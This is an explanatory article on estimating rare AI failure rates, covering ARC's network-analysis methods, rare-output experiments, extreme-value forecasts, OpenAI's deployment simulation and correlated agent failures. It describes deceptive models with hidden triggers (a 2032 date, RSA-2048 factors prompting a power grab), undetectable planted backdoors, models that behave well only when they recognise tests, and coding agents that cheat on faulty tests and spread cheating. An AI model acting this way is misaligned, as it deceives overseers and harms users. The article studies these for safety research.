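The Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of AI safety, wants to estimate such probabilities by analysing the network itself. Its main example is an AI assistant that reads a description of an engineering project and suggests an action. A second network, the catastrophe detector, outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. Together, the two form a single network that turns a description into a 0 or a 1, and the failure probability is its average output over a stated distribution of descriptions.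 The weights are fixed, so only the choice of description is random. A red team (people who try to make the system fail) can supply the distribution even if it never finds a description that causes a failure.

### Multiplying the conditions

If a failure needs several independent conditions, researchers can estimate the probability of each and multiply the results. Suppose the detector reacts only when an action scores too high on 20 internal measures at once, and researchers find the feature inside the assistant that drives each measure. If every feature is active on one input in 100, and the features are independent, all 20 are active with probability (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too rare for anyone to observe by sampling. But with 40,000 inputs, researchers could measure each feature's frequency to within about 5% and the product to within about 22%.

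Hidden correlation is the weak point of estimating a failure's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its conditions. Eric Neyman's *ARC progress update* (2025) gives an example in which failure requires three independent conditions that each hold on one input in a million, so its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. If one input in a billion instead comes from an unusual source that meets all three conditions together, each condition becomes only 0.1% more frequent, but the true failure probability rises to one in a billion. Multiplying then gives an answer a billion times too low. Checking the conditions in pairs would reveal the problem only after billions of samples, because each pair also occurs about once in a billion inputs. Researchers would have to find the common cause in the network or in the data.

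The center argues that rough estimates would still be useful against deceptive models, which behave well in training so that they can cause harm later. Hilton's example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a model has to distinguish tests from real use, and it will occasionally make a mistake. Suppose it mistakes a test for real use once in a trillion inputs, while a harmless model would produce a catastrophic plan by chance with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. Testers would almost certainly see no difference between the models, but they could still distinguish them using an estimate that was wrong by a factor of a million.

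The center's general plan is to approximate the distribution of activity in every layer, from the inputs to the detector's output. The simplest version uses a multivariate normal distribution for each layer. A more ambitious one treats the activity as a sum of independent features. But an approximation with a good overall fit can leave out what matters for rare events. For example, a feature that tracks how lethal an action is could be very informative about catastrophes but almost useless for describing ordinary inputs. The center lists finding a more suitable measure of fit among its major open questions.

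### Rare tokens in small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem experimentally in transformers with one, two and four layers. The models always output the token with the highest logit, the score a model gives to each possible next token. The inputs came from eight simple distributions in which every token was independent of the others. One consisted of random hexadecimal characters, and another of "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by fragments in capital letters. For each distribution, they picked 256 target tokens, each of which the model outputs with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

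The researchers measured the true probabilities with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) samples. They then limited each method to compute equal to about 65,000 runs of the model. Drawing that many samples directly gives a 48% chance of seeing a one-in-100,000 output, but only a 0.007% chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion output.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. The first uses a linear approximation to score each token at each position by how much it raises the target's logit on average, then multiplies the token's probability by exp(score/T), where T is a constant. This exponential tilting treats each token separately, so it misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens, such as a logit that rises only when the last two tokens match. The second method tilts the probability of whole inputs by the target's actual logit, and samples them with a random walk that replaces one token per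 step.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates the tail from the fit, so it doesn't need an input that produces the target. The simplest version is the normal fit that missed the tails in Hilton's account. A better one, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the final activity on each input into two uncorrelated parts, a and b. Part a lies along a direction that favours the target, and b is the rest. If a and b are also independent, any a can go with any b, so n inputs give n² combinations, or about 4.3 billion for 65,536 inputs. The estimated probability of the target is the share of combinations in which it has the highest logit.

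Both importance-sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the normal fit. The normal fit did barely better than a constant guess, which is roughly equivalent to direct sampling at these probabilities. Of the two importance-sampling methods, the token-by-token tilt worked better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, probably because larger models are less linear.

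This was a negative result for the Alignment Research Center's own approach, but its paper *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains why the center still prefers that approach. A model might, for example, output the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed to be impossible to reverse. Nobody can find an input that produces a given hash, so importance sampling would estimate that hash's probability as zero. But treating the hash as random gives each output a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁷.

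The center also wants to train models to lower the estimated chance of failure. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that cause failures and training on them, which developers already do. A method that works from the model's activity might reduce failures that nobody has found. The experiment was far from that goal because it studied a single unwanted token, which a simple filter can block, while the failures that worry the center involve long replies or actions in the outside world.

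### Which error is worse?

An adjustment to the estimates helped importance sampling in that ranking. The methods often returned zero, which has an infinite penalty under the Itakura–Saito loss, so Wu and Hilton passed every method's estimates x through a fitted curve, axᶜ + b, before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have.

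They propose a loss that stays finite at zero. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from p to q,

with a further weight so that rare and less rare targets count about equally. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite, and α sets which kind of error costs more. At α = 2 and ε = 0, this is the Itakura–Saito loss, under which an estimate 1,000 times too low costs 992 and one 1,000 times too high costs only 5.9. At α = 1.5, the two directions cost nearly the same.

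Without the fitted curve, the importance-sampling estimates often fell to zero for the rarest targets. Quadratic logit decomposition's estimates never did, but they were too high, especially for those targets, probably because the method treats uncorrelated parts as independent. Uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. For example, let A be a standard normal variable, and let B equal A or −A depending on a coin toss. A and B are uncorrelated, yet both exceed 4 with a probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, 16,000 times the product of their separate probabilities. Multiplying gives too low an answer here, but in the transformers the estimates were mostly too high.

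Parulekar and Liu's own method applies splitting to the network's final activity. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target wins when the score reaches zero. They start with a population of activity patterns and set a threshold score that some pass. They discard the rest, copy the survivors and change the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the threshold. Then they raise the threshold and repeat. If a tenth of the population passes at each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion.

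The random moves need a probability distribution over activity patterns, and Parulekar and Liu fit a heavy-tailed one to ordinary inputs. In tuning, normal tails typically gave about five times the loss. This method also assumes that the coordinates are independent, though more explicitly. The sampler can also reach patterns that no real input would produce.

With roughly symmetric penalties, splitting beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. With the Itakura–Saito loss, quadratic logit decomposition did better because its errors were mostly in the direction that this loss penalizes less. Splitting was more accurate on average but less consistent, and some of its estimates were far too low. The "true" values are also uncertain for the rarest targets. A one-in-a-billion output appears only about four times in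 2³² samples, so its measured probability has a standard error of nearly 50%.

A developer who fears missing a catastrophe could reasonably choose the method that overestimates the chance of failure. However, its good score doesn't mean that it models the network well, and it might underestimate the chance in another model.

### Following a distribution through the layers

In May 2026, the center's researchers presented a setting in which analysing the weights is clearly more efficient than sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* considers fully connected networks with random normal weights. It gives an algorithm that uses the weights of one particular network to estimate that network's average output over normally distributed inputs. This is a quenched average, because the weights are fixed and only the inputs vary.

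The algorithm, called cumulant propagation, describes the activity in each layer by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution and measure departures from it. In a wide random network, each neuron's input is nearly normal because it is a sum of many weakly dependent terms, so its higher-order cumulants are small. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and updates them layer by layer to get the means at the final layer, without running any inputs through the network.

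Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants by an exact formula, but the activation function requires an approximation. Take two neurons whose inputs are standard normal with correlation ρ. After ReLU, each has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, and their covariance is

ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + smaller terms.

In a network 256 neurons wide, a typical correlation is around 1/√256, or 0.06, so keeping only the first term changes the covariance by about 2%. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1, so the same shortcut would give a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341 at any width. The algorithm therefore calculates such terms separately. When the researchers removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

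If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, its mean squared error falls in proportion to n^(−K). It provably reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in a time of order n/ε². Sampling takes a time of order n²/ε², because it needs about 1/ε² inputs and each run takes about n² operations. The algorithm is therefore faster by a factor of n, apart from constants that don't depend on n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, which do not include ReLU. It also requires a fixed number of layers and an error tolerance ε² at most of order 1/n².

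The theorem bounds the estimator's average error over random networks, so it is a typical-case result even though the estimator works on one network at a time. A developer can rely on it for almost any network with random weights, but it does not cover a network that training has selected for unusual properties.

In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling that used equal computation by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and between 10 and 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the advantage in running time was generally smaller, which the researchers attribute mainly to inefficient code.

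### The tail test

The researchers created rare events by replacing the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if a neuron's input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the algorithm tracked cumulants up to third order. It used as much computation as 5,695 samples would have.

Sampling becomes worse than guessing zero when the probability drops below 1/5,695, or about 1.8 in 10,000. At probabilities 100 times lower, around 1.8 in a million, cumulant propagation still had a relative error under 30%. Direct sampling with the same budget would have an error of about 1,000%, and would need about 6 million samples to reach 30%. Cumulant propagation remained the best method until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695. At still lower probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero.

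The researchers also estimated the mean and variance of each neuron's input from samples and extrapolated with a normal curve. Adding a sampled third cumulant improved the results, and calculating the cumulants from the weights improved them again. To see why the third cumulant matters, consider a variable with mean 0, variance 1 and a small third cumulant κ. To first order, the probability that it exceeds c is the normal tail plus

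κ (c² − 1) exp(−c²/2) / (6√(2π)).

With κ = 0.1 and c = 3, the correction raises the probability from 0.00135 to 0.00194. At c = 5, the correction is twice as large as the normal tail, and if κ is −0.1 the formula gives a negative probability. As with the coin tosses, the correction fails far enough into the tail, so cumulant propagation extends the range of measurable probabilities, but only up to a limit.

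Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, developers could in principle train a network to lower them. The researchers tried this on a simpler task, training a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, and it worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They hope such training could make a model avoid a dangerous event that never appeared in its training samples.

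### From random networks to trained ones

The center's larger goal is the "matching sampling principle", which Neyman states roughly as follows. For every architecture there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation of limited length. Given the explanation and as much time as N runs of the network would take, the estimator is at least as accurate as N random samples. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning it deduces its answer from the network's structure. An explanation could simply contain the answer, so the principle requires accuracy on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

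For example, suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs. Distinguishing this from 50% by sampling takes about 10,000 inputs. If the explanation shows that only the first ten bits matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of them and get the exact answer. The explanation needn't make sense to a person, and may be as large as the network.

An explanation is of little use if it can't be found. In another version of the principle, which the center calls "train and explain", a second algorithm follows the training and builds the explanation as the network learns. Neyman thinks this might take as much compute as the training, and considers it well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

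The principle is still a conjecture. By late 2025, the center had an algorithm that matched sampling at estimating the probability that a random direction lies on the right side of many random planes. For a perceptron with continuous weights, this probability is the share of weight settings that fit a random training set. The algorithm adds one plane at a time and approximates the result with a polynomial.

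Depth is an obstacle even for random networks. The researchers conjecture that the mean squared error of cumulant propagation grows at most as L^K for L hidden layers, so doubling the depth could multiply it by eight when K = 3. The error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites outsiders to improve on the algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The contest also uses random networks, though its co-organiser, AIcrowd, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

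Training gives the weights structure that the algorithm's approximations leave out. The researchers suggest treating the weights as the sum of a structured part that training selected and a random part, but they have not yet worked out how to do this. They also expect to need a record of the training. None of their experiments included attention layers, which every transformer has.

The calculation also needs an input distribution that can be written down. Researchers can do this for board games or simulated physics, but not for the prompts people send to a chatbot. They could use prompts generated by another language model as the distribution, but they would then have to explain that model too, and it learned from real text.

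### Correlations in the world

The Alignment Research Center's website links to a critique of its plans by a former researcher, David Matolcsi, who doubts that anyone can estimate failure rates on real prompts this way. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically whenever a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. Multiplying the three frequencies gives a failure rate of 8 × 10⁻¹². But people who write very unkind prompts may also write untrue ones. If a tenth of the unkind prompts also had the other two properties, the true rate would be 2 in 100,000, or 2.5 million times higher. This correlation comes from how people write prompts, so studying the network might never reveal it.

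The center answers that an estimate only has to be as good as the information in the model allows. If the model has learned that unkindness and untruth go together, that correlation is somewhere in its weights, and a good explanation should include it. Matolcsi considers this a reasonable standard but thinks accepting it means giving up on estimating everyday failures, since a model probably has no information about how often users will provoke it into misbehaving.

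He also finds the standard hard to pin down. It could refer to regularities that training has built into the weights because they improve performance. Matolcsi tried for a year to understand this version while working at the center and still can't explain it. Or it could refer to a probability that a scheming model uses in its own plans, such as the chance that a signal to act will arrive. A developer would like to know that number, but extracting it is the older problem of getting a model to reveal what it believes, and following distributions through layers doesn't obviously help.

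In 2026, a researcher at the center said the group now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, a bolder goal than it had stated before. For example, if two chess programs play each other, an estimator should predict how much losing a queen reduces one program's chance of winning, and do so more accurately than playing out a set of games would. Only facts about outside data may go unexplained, such as "Obama" tending to follow "Barack", and these should be as simple as possible. The claim that a certain model always behaves well would not qualify, because it is about as complicated as the model itself. A model's deception therefore couldn't be left unexplained.

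This makes the claim much easier to test, because messy data could no longer explain a failure on chess programs. It doesn't yet answer the objection about prompts. A colleague at the center had earlier conceded that no realistic safety application can avoid the problem, because any model that poses such risks will have learned from real data.

Matolcsi is more hopeful about using the estimates only as a training signal. An attacker would look for prompt distributions with high estimated risk, and the developer would train the model to lower that estimate. The estimates wouldn't have to be accurate probabilities, but they would have to track the real danger closely enough that training didn't just exploit their errors, as it can with a proxy reward.

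His deepest doubt is whether good estimates are possible at all. Suppose someone prompts a chatbot with ten random dictionary words, and we want the probability that it writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A reply could end that way through countless unlikely sequences of words, and he sees no way to add up their probabilities. Direct measurement with a good proposal distribution might give an estimate for one fixed prompt, but here the prompt is random too.

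### Triggers that nobody can produce

A model can easily recognise some triggers that are practically impossible to find. Matolcsi repeats an old example from Paul Christiano, the center's founder, in which a model behaves perfectly until a prompt contains the two secret prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number, and then tries to seize power. The model can check the primes with a single multiplication, but a random number of up to 1,024 bits has about a 10⁻³⁰⁸ chance of being one of them.

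No tester could trigger this behaviour today, though someone with enough computing power might later. Even a perfect estimate wouldn't help much, because the correct failure probability is astronomically small on any distribution people could write down now. If developers trained the model to reduce that probability, the training signal would be too small to distinguish from errors in the rest of the estimate. The center accepts that it will need more sophisticated methods for such cases, and Matolcsi knows of no proposed solution.

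The trigger might still be detectable inside the network. A network that checks for the primes must contain some way to multiply numbers and compare the result with RSA-2048, and an explanation of the network could include this check. Developers could then ask what the model does when the check succeeds, instead of how often it succeeds, and would not need to carry out the impossible search for the primes. But someone would first have to recognise the check among everything else the network does.

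Even that can't work in general for someone who has only the finished weights. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a network can plant behaviour in it that no efficient test will detect. The center's conjecture allows for this by giving the estimator information about how the weights were produced, including any deliberate tampering. A developer can record that information while training a model, but a company that downloads the finished weights has to trust whoever made them.

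## Do estimated failure rates carry over to deployment?

All the estimates so far apply to a specified set of prompts. A released model receives far more prompts than any test contains, and many are of kinds the testers left out. Thousands of copies may also work at once and read each other's output. The simplest difference is the number of prompts, and statisticians have a well-developed theory for it.

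### The largest of many draws

Extreme-value theory describes the largest of many random draws. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-1,000-years flood from a century of river records. If one draw stays below x with probability F(x), the largest of n independent draws stays below x with probability F(x)ⁿ. Suppose a variable exceeds x with probability e^(−x). The largest of n draws then stays below ln n + z with probability

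(1 − e^(−z)/n)ⁿ,

which approaches exp(−e^(−z)) as n grows. This limit is the Gumbel distribution. Ten times as many draws raise the largest value by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, but leave its spread unchanged.

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is the counterpart, for maxima, of the central limit theorem for sums. If the largest of n draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a limiting distribution as n grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. There are so few because a limiting distribution must keep its shape when one takes the largest of several draws from it. This requirement arises because one can find the largest of a million draws by splitting them into 1,000 groups and taking the largest of the group maxima. The Gumbel distribution meets it. Its cumulative distribution function is exp(−e^(−z)), and raising this to the power m, which gives the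 distribution of the largest of m draws, only moves the curve to the right by ln m.

Exponential, normal and lognormal variables lead to the Gumbel family. Power-law tails lead to the Fréchet family, in which the largest value grows as a power of n. For example, if a variable exceeds x with probability x⁻³, drawing ten times as many values roughly doubles the largest one. The reverse Weibull family covers many variables with a hard upper limit, which the largest value approaches as n grows.

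### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this theory to predict how a model will do on far more queries than anyone has tested. They start from each query's failure probability p, the chance that a sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. This number carries information even when every reply in the test was harmless. They convert it to a score,

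ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assume that the share S of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line in the tail, ln S = aψ + b. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. One query in n should then score above −(ln n + b)/a, which means that −ln p for the worst query falls as a power of n.

Suppose that one test query in 100 has a failure probability p of at least one in 9 million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 3,000. The values of −ln p are about 16 and 8, so −ln p for the worst query halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries should have a failure probability of about 2%, and the worst of a million about 37%. A developer can make this forecast even if nothing went wrong in the test.

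For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them on separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. As a baseline, they fitted a normal curve to all the test scores. The table converts the average forecasting errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

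| Forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten scores | Typical error, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability of any query | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of queries above a set failure probability | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one reply per query | 19-fold | 330-fold |
| Highest probability of a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question | 1.15-fold | 1.3-fold |

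The line's forecasts of the highest failure probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal curve's forecasts. Larger tests improved the line's forecasts much more than the normal curve's, presumably because the top ten scores then lie further into the tail. Jones and colleagues also found that the chance of at least one failure can be high even when no single query is dangerous.

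To save computing time, Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one pre-written harmful sentence, which a model can compute in a single pass. But a real reply could give the same information in different words, so they also sampled 100 to 500 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies to each of 10,000 queries. Their predictions of the highest failure probability were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5, and they correctly predicted whether it would exceed one half 75% of the time.

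Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to get the failure probabilities instead. They tested this on 7,725 reworded harmful requests, using 30% as the test set and 70% as the deployment set. If a share F of test queries have a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − Fⁿ. This formula matched the results well, but the check was easy because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and a random split leaves wordings of almost every request in both. Dorman and colleagues similarly propose combining detailed estimates for a few prompts with extrapolation to many, but haven't tried it.

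### When the line bends

The theorem doesn't guarantee a straight line at the sizes that matter. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, one in 100 exceeds 2.33 and one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09. A line through these points puts the one-in-a-million score at 5.38, but the true value is 4.75. This forecast is too high, but it would be too low if the tail were heavier than exponential. Jones and colleagues justify the straight line by analogy with the scaling laws for training loss, and their evidence is that the forecasts worked.

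Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, independently tested the method on eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They used 85,601 toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and defined failure as a reply that begins with an offensive word. Forecasts made from 44 test prompts were too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the median shortfall ranged from 5-fold to 246-fold across models, with no clear trend by model size.

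This is a harsh test, since it picks the worst size for each model, and the top ten of 44 scores barely count as a tail. But Schwarzer and Niekum also identify a cause of error that a better curve wouldn't remove. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 belongs to an especially dangerous kind. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing that kind, while a deployment of a million will include about ten such prompts. If the test misses them, the fitted line describes only the other prompts, however well it fits.

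They train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly divide a large set of prompts into a small test and a large deployment, and use the forecast's error as the training loss. In a game where users try to extract a password, this cut the forecast's squared error on new passwords about 60-fold. But in the first runs on the toxic prompts, the forecasts improved while the models' replies collapsed, mostly into strings of asterisks. A gentler version left ordinary replies nearly intact and cut the squared error about threefold. The training needs enough prompts to simulate a deployment, so it can't prepare a model for a kind of prompt that nobody has collected.

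### Trying the same prompt again

A user who gets a refusal can send the same prompt again, so the risk in deployment depends on how failure probabilities vary across prompts as well as on their average. If every prompt has a 1% chance of failure, trying each one 100 times will produce at least one failure on about 63% of prompts. If 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, 100 tries each will produce failures on only 1% of prompts. With one try per prompt, the average failure rate is 1% in both cases.

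For a single prompt with failure probability p, the chance that k tries produce no failure is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially with k. But in experiments on jailbreaks and mathematics problems, the average of this chance over many prompts fell much more slowly, as a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show how both can be true. After k tries, most of the prompts that haven't yet produced a failure are those with p below about 1/k. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of prompts with p that low is proportional to k^(−b), and so is the average chance of no failure.

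For example, when p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is exactly 1/(k + 1). At b = 0.5, halving the average takes four times as many tries. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average implies a power-law density of p near zero.

In data on 159 harmful requests, the chance of seeing no failure on a given request fell exponentially with the number of tries, as expected. The average of this chance across requests followed a power law for most models, but fell faster for Llama 3 8B. That model failed at least once on every request within the tries allowed, so it had no group of requests with failure probabilities close to zero.

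Schaeffer and colleagues then fitted a curve to the single-try probabilities and used it to predict the power law. On artificial data with a known exponent, the relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a line to the averages. But 1,000 tries at a prompt are too few to distinguish a failure probability of one in a million from zero, so the prediction for very many tries depends on the curve's assumed shape near zero. If 5% of prompts can never fail, the average levels off at 5% and stops following the power law.

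### A rate belongs to a distribution

Let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities of prompt x in testing and in deployment, and let f(x) be the model's failure probability on it. The failure rate in deployment is

Σ P(x) × [Q(x)/P(x)] × f(x).

The ratio Q(x)/P(x) is a likelihood ratio, the same kind of weight that importance sampling uses for replies. If it never exceeds 10, the failure rate in deployment is at most ten times the rate in testing. Without such a limit, the rate in testing gives no upper bound on the rate in deployment.

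Suppose one kind of prompt makes up one in a million test prompts but 1% of real ones, perhaps because of a new product feature, and the model fails on half of them. These prompts cause one failure per 2 million test prompts but one per 200 real prompts. Reweighting would correct this by counting each such test prompt 10,000 times, but a test of 100,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, leaving nothing to reweight. If the test distribution excludes this kind of prompt, the ratio of its real frequency to its test frequency is infinite, and no number of test prompts will help. A hidden trigger is an extreme case of this mismatch between test and real prompts.

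The ratio is also hard to estimate, because nobody knows the distribution of real prompts. With samples of both test and real prompts, a developer could train a classifier to tell them apart and convert its odds into an estimate of the ratio. But before release, there are no samples of what people will ask the new model.

A test distribution can be close to the real one on average and still miss prompts that will appear in deployment. If one real prompt in a million is of a kind absent from the test distribution, the KL divergence of the test distribution from the real one is only about 0.000001, but a billion queries will include about 1,000 such prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that, however small the KL divergence, the worst cases of two distributions can differ by any amount once the deployment is large enough.

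### Forecasts checked against real use

The best check of estimated rates against real use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a replacement. Automated graders measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, and later in real traffic. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the real rates. OpenAI says in its June 2026 announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, that it has started using the method alongside its other safety checks.

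Most forecasts for three models were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, and the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. A forecast of no change would probably correlate well too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Developers most need to know about the kinds whose rate changed by at least half, and the simulation did better than that assumption for 8 of those 11.

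In the largest error, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite its replies from real conversations. Some rates were still far off even with the right prompts, mainly because the simulated software differed from the real product. With a perfect copy of the software, the change in prompts would have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold.

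WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI had expected that people who volunteered to share their chats might have left out sensitive uses. Still, forecasts from WildChat were off by only 2.4-fold on average, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from recent traffic. Distribution shift therefore seems to be a modest problem for common misbehaviour in ordinary chat. These results are weaker evidence about rare failures, which may depend on kinds of prompt that barely affect the rates of common failures. Williams and colleagues say that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

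Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder for a model to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each standard evaluation as tests, but only about 5% of the real or simulated ones. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could therefore pass every standard evaluation and still behave badly in deployment.

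### Failing together

Suppose a developer runs a million copies of a model, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing today. The expected number of failures is one. If the copies fail independently, the variance is also about 1, and the chance of at least one failure is 63%. If they all fail together or not at all, the variance is about a million, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that every copy fails today.

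In general, if any two copies' failures have correlation ρ, the variance of the number of failures among n copies is

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With a million copies, a correlation of only 0.001 between their failures raises the variance in the number of failures from 1 to about 1,000. Testing one copy at a time can't detect this, because the correlation doesn't change each copy's own failure rate.

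Copies of one model have the same weights, so they have the same probability f(x) of failing on a given prompt x. If a prompt spreads online and many people send it at once, their copies' failures are correlated. The correlation ρ is the variance of f(x) across prompts divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average of f(x). It ranges from 0, when all prompts are equally risky, to 1, when every prompt either always or never causes a failure. The same variation in f(x) that makes repeated tries slower to produce a failure also makes copies fail together.

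Failures can also cause other failures. Suppose each failure directly triggers a Poisson-distributed number of others, with mean R. For R below 1, this multiplies the expected total by 1/(1 − R) and the variance by 1/(1 − R)³. At R = 0.9, the mean is 10 times as large and the variance 1,000 times as large. Testing copies in isolation would miss the failures they trigger in each other, and so underestimate the mean as well as the variance.

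Vaid found evidence that cheating can spread in this way, in 17 preregistered experiments covering 20,111 agent sessions with six leading models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to write code to fit the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

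The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, which encouraged cheating by itself. The comparison with lone agents therefore overstates the teammate's effect. A later experiment changed only the record, and showing one accepted cheat raised the share of cheaters from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

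Cheating spread even when an AI reviewer caught it. The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation (70%, versus 32% of those who had seen an empty record). The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

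Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each network with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent could see the latest code from six neighbours, unlabelled. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. The 44% and 2% rates given earlier, for agents with and without a cheating neighbour, come from these networks. None of the 3,055 submissions on the other problem was a cheat, so the evidence from the networks comes from a single problem.

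The experiments that changed only the record show that seeing a cheat causes more cheating. The contrast between neighbours is weaker evidence, because agents in the same network also shared a problem and a round, either of which could make them cheat together. In most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how often one would appear in real use. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test that honest work could not pass. Cheating was also common in these experiments, and nobody seems to have tested whether a one-in-a-million failure would spread from agent to agent.

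Some evidence suggests similar spread outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a cheat that nobody had planted and that reached other agents through a shared library of accepted work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives a more cautious account of another case, in which agents exchanged exploits on a message board. Agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have attracted cheaters more than it led agents to cheat.

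Measuring correlated failures takes many agents, because a developer has to test whole groups and the rule of three applies to the number of groups. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of 256-agent networks fail together takes about 300 networks with no such failure, or 76,800 agents. Testing the same number of agents independently, with no failures, would show with the same confidence that a single agent's failure rate is below about 4 in 100,000.
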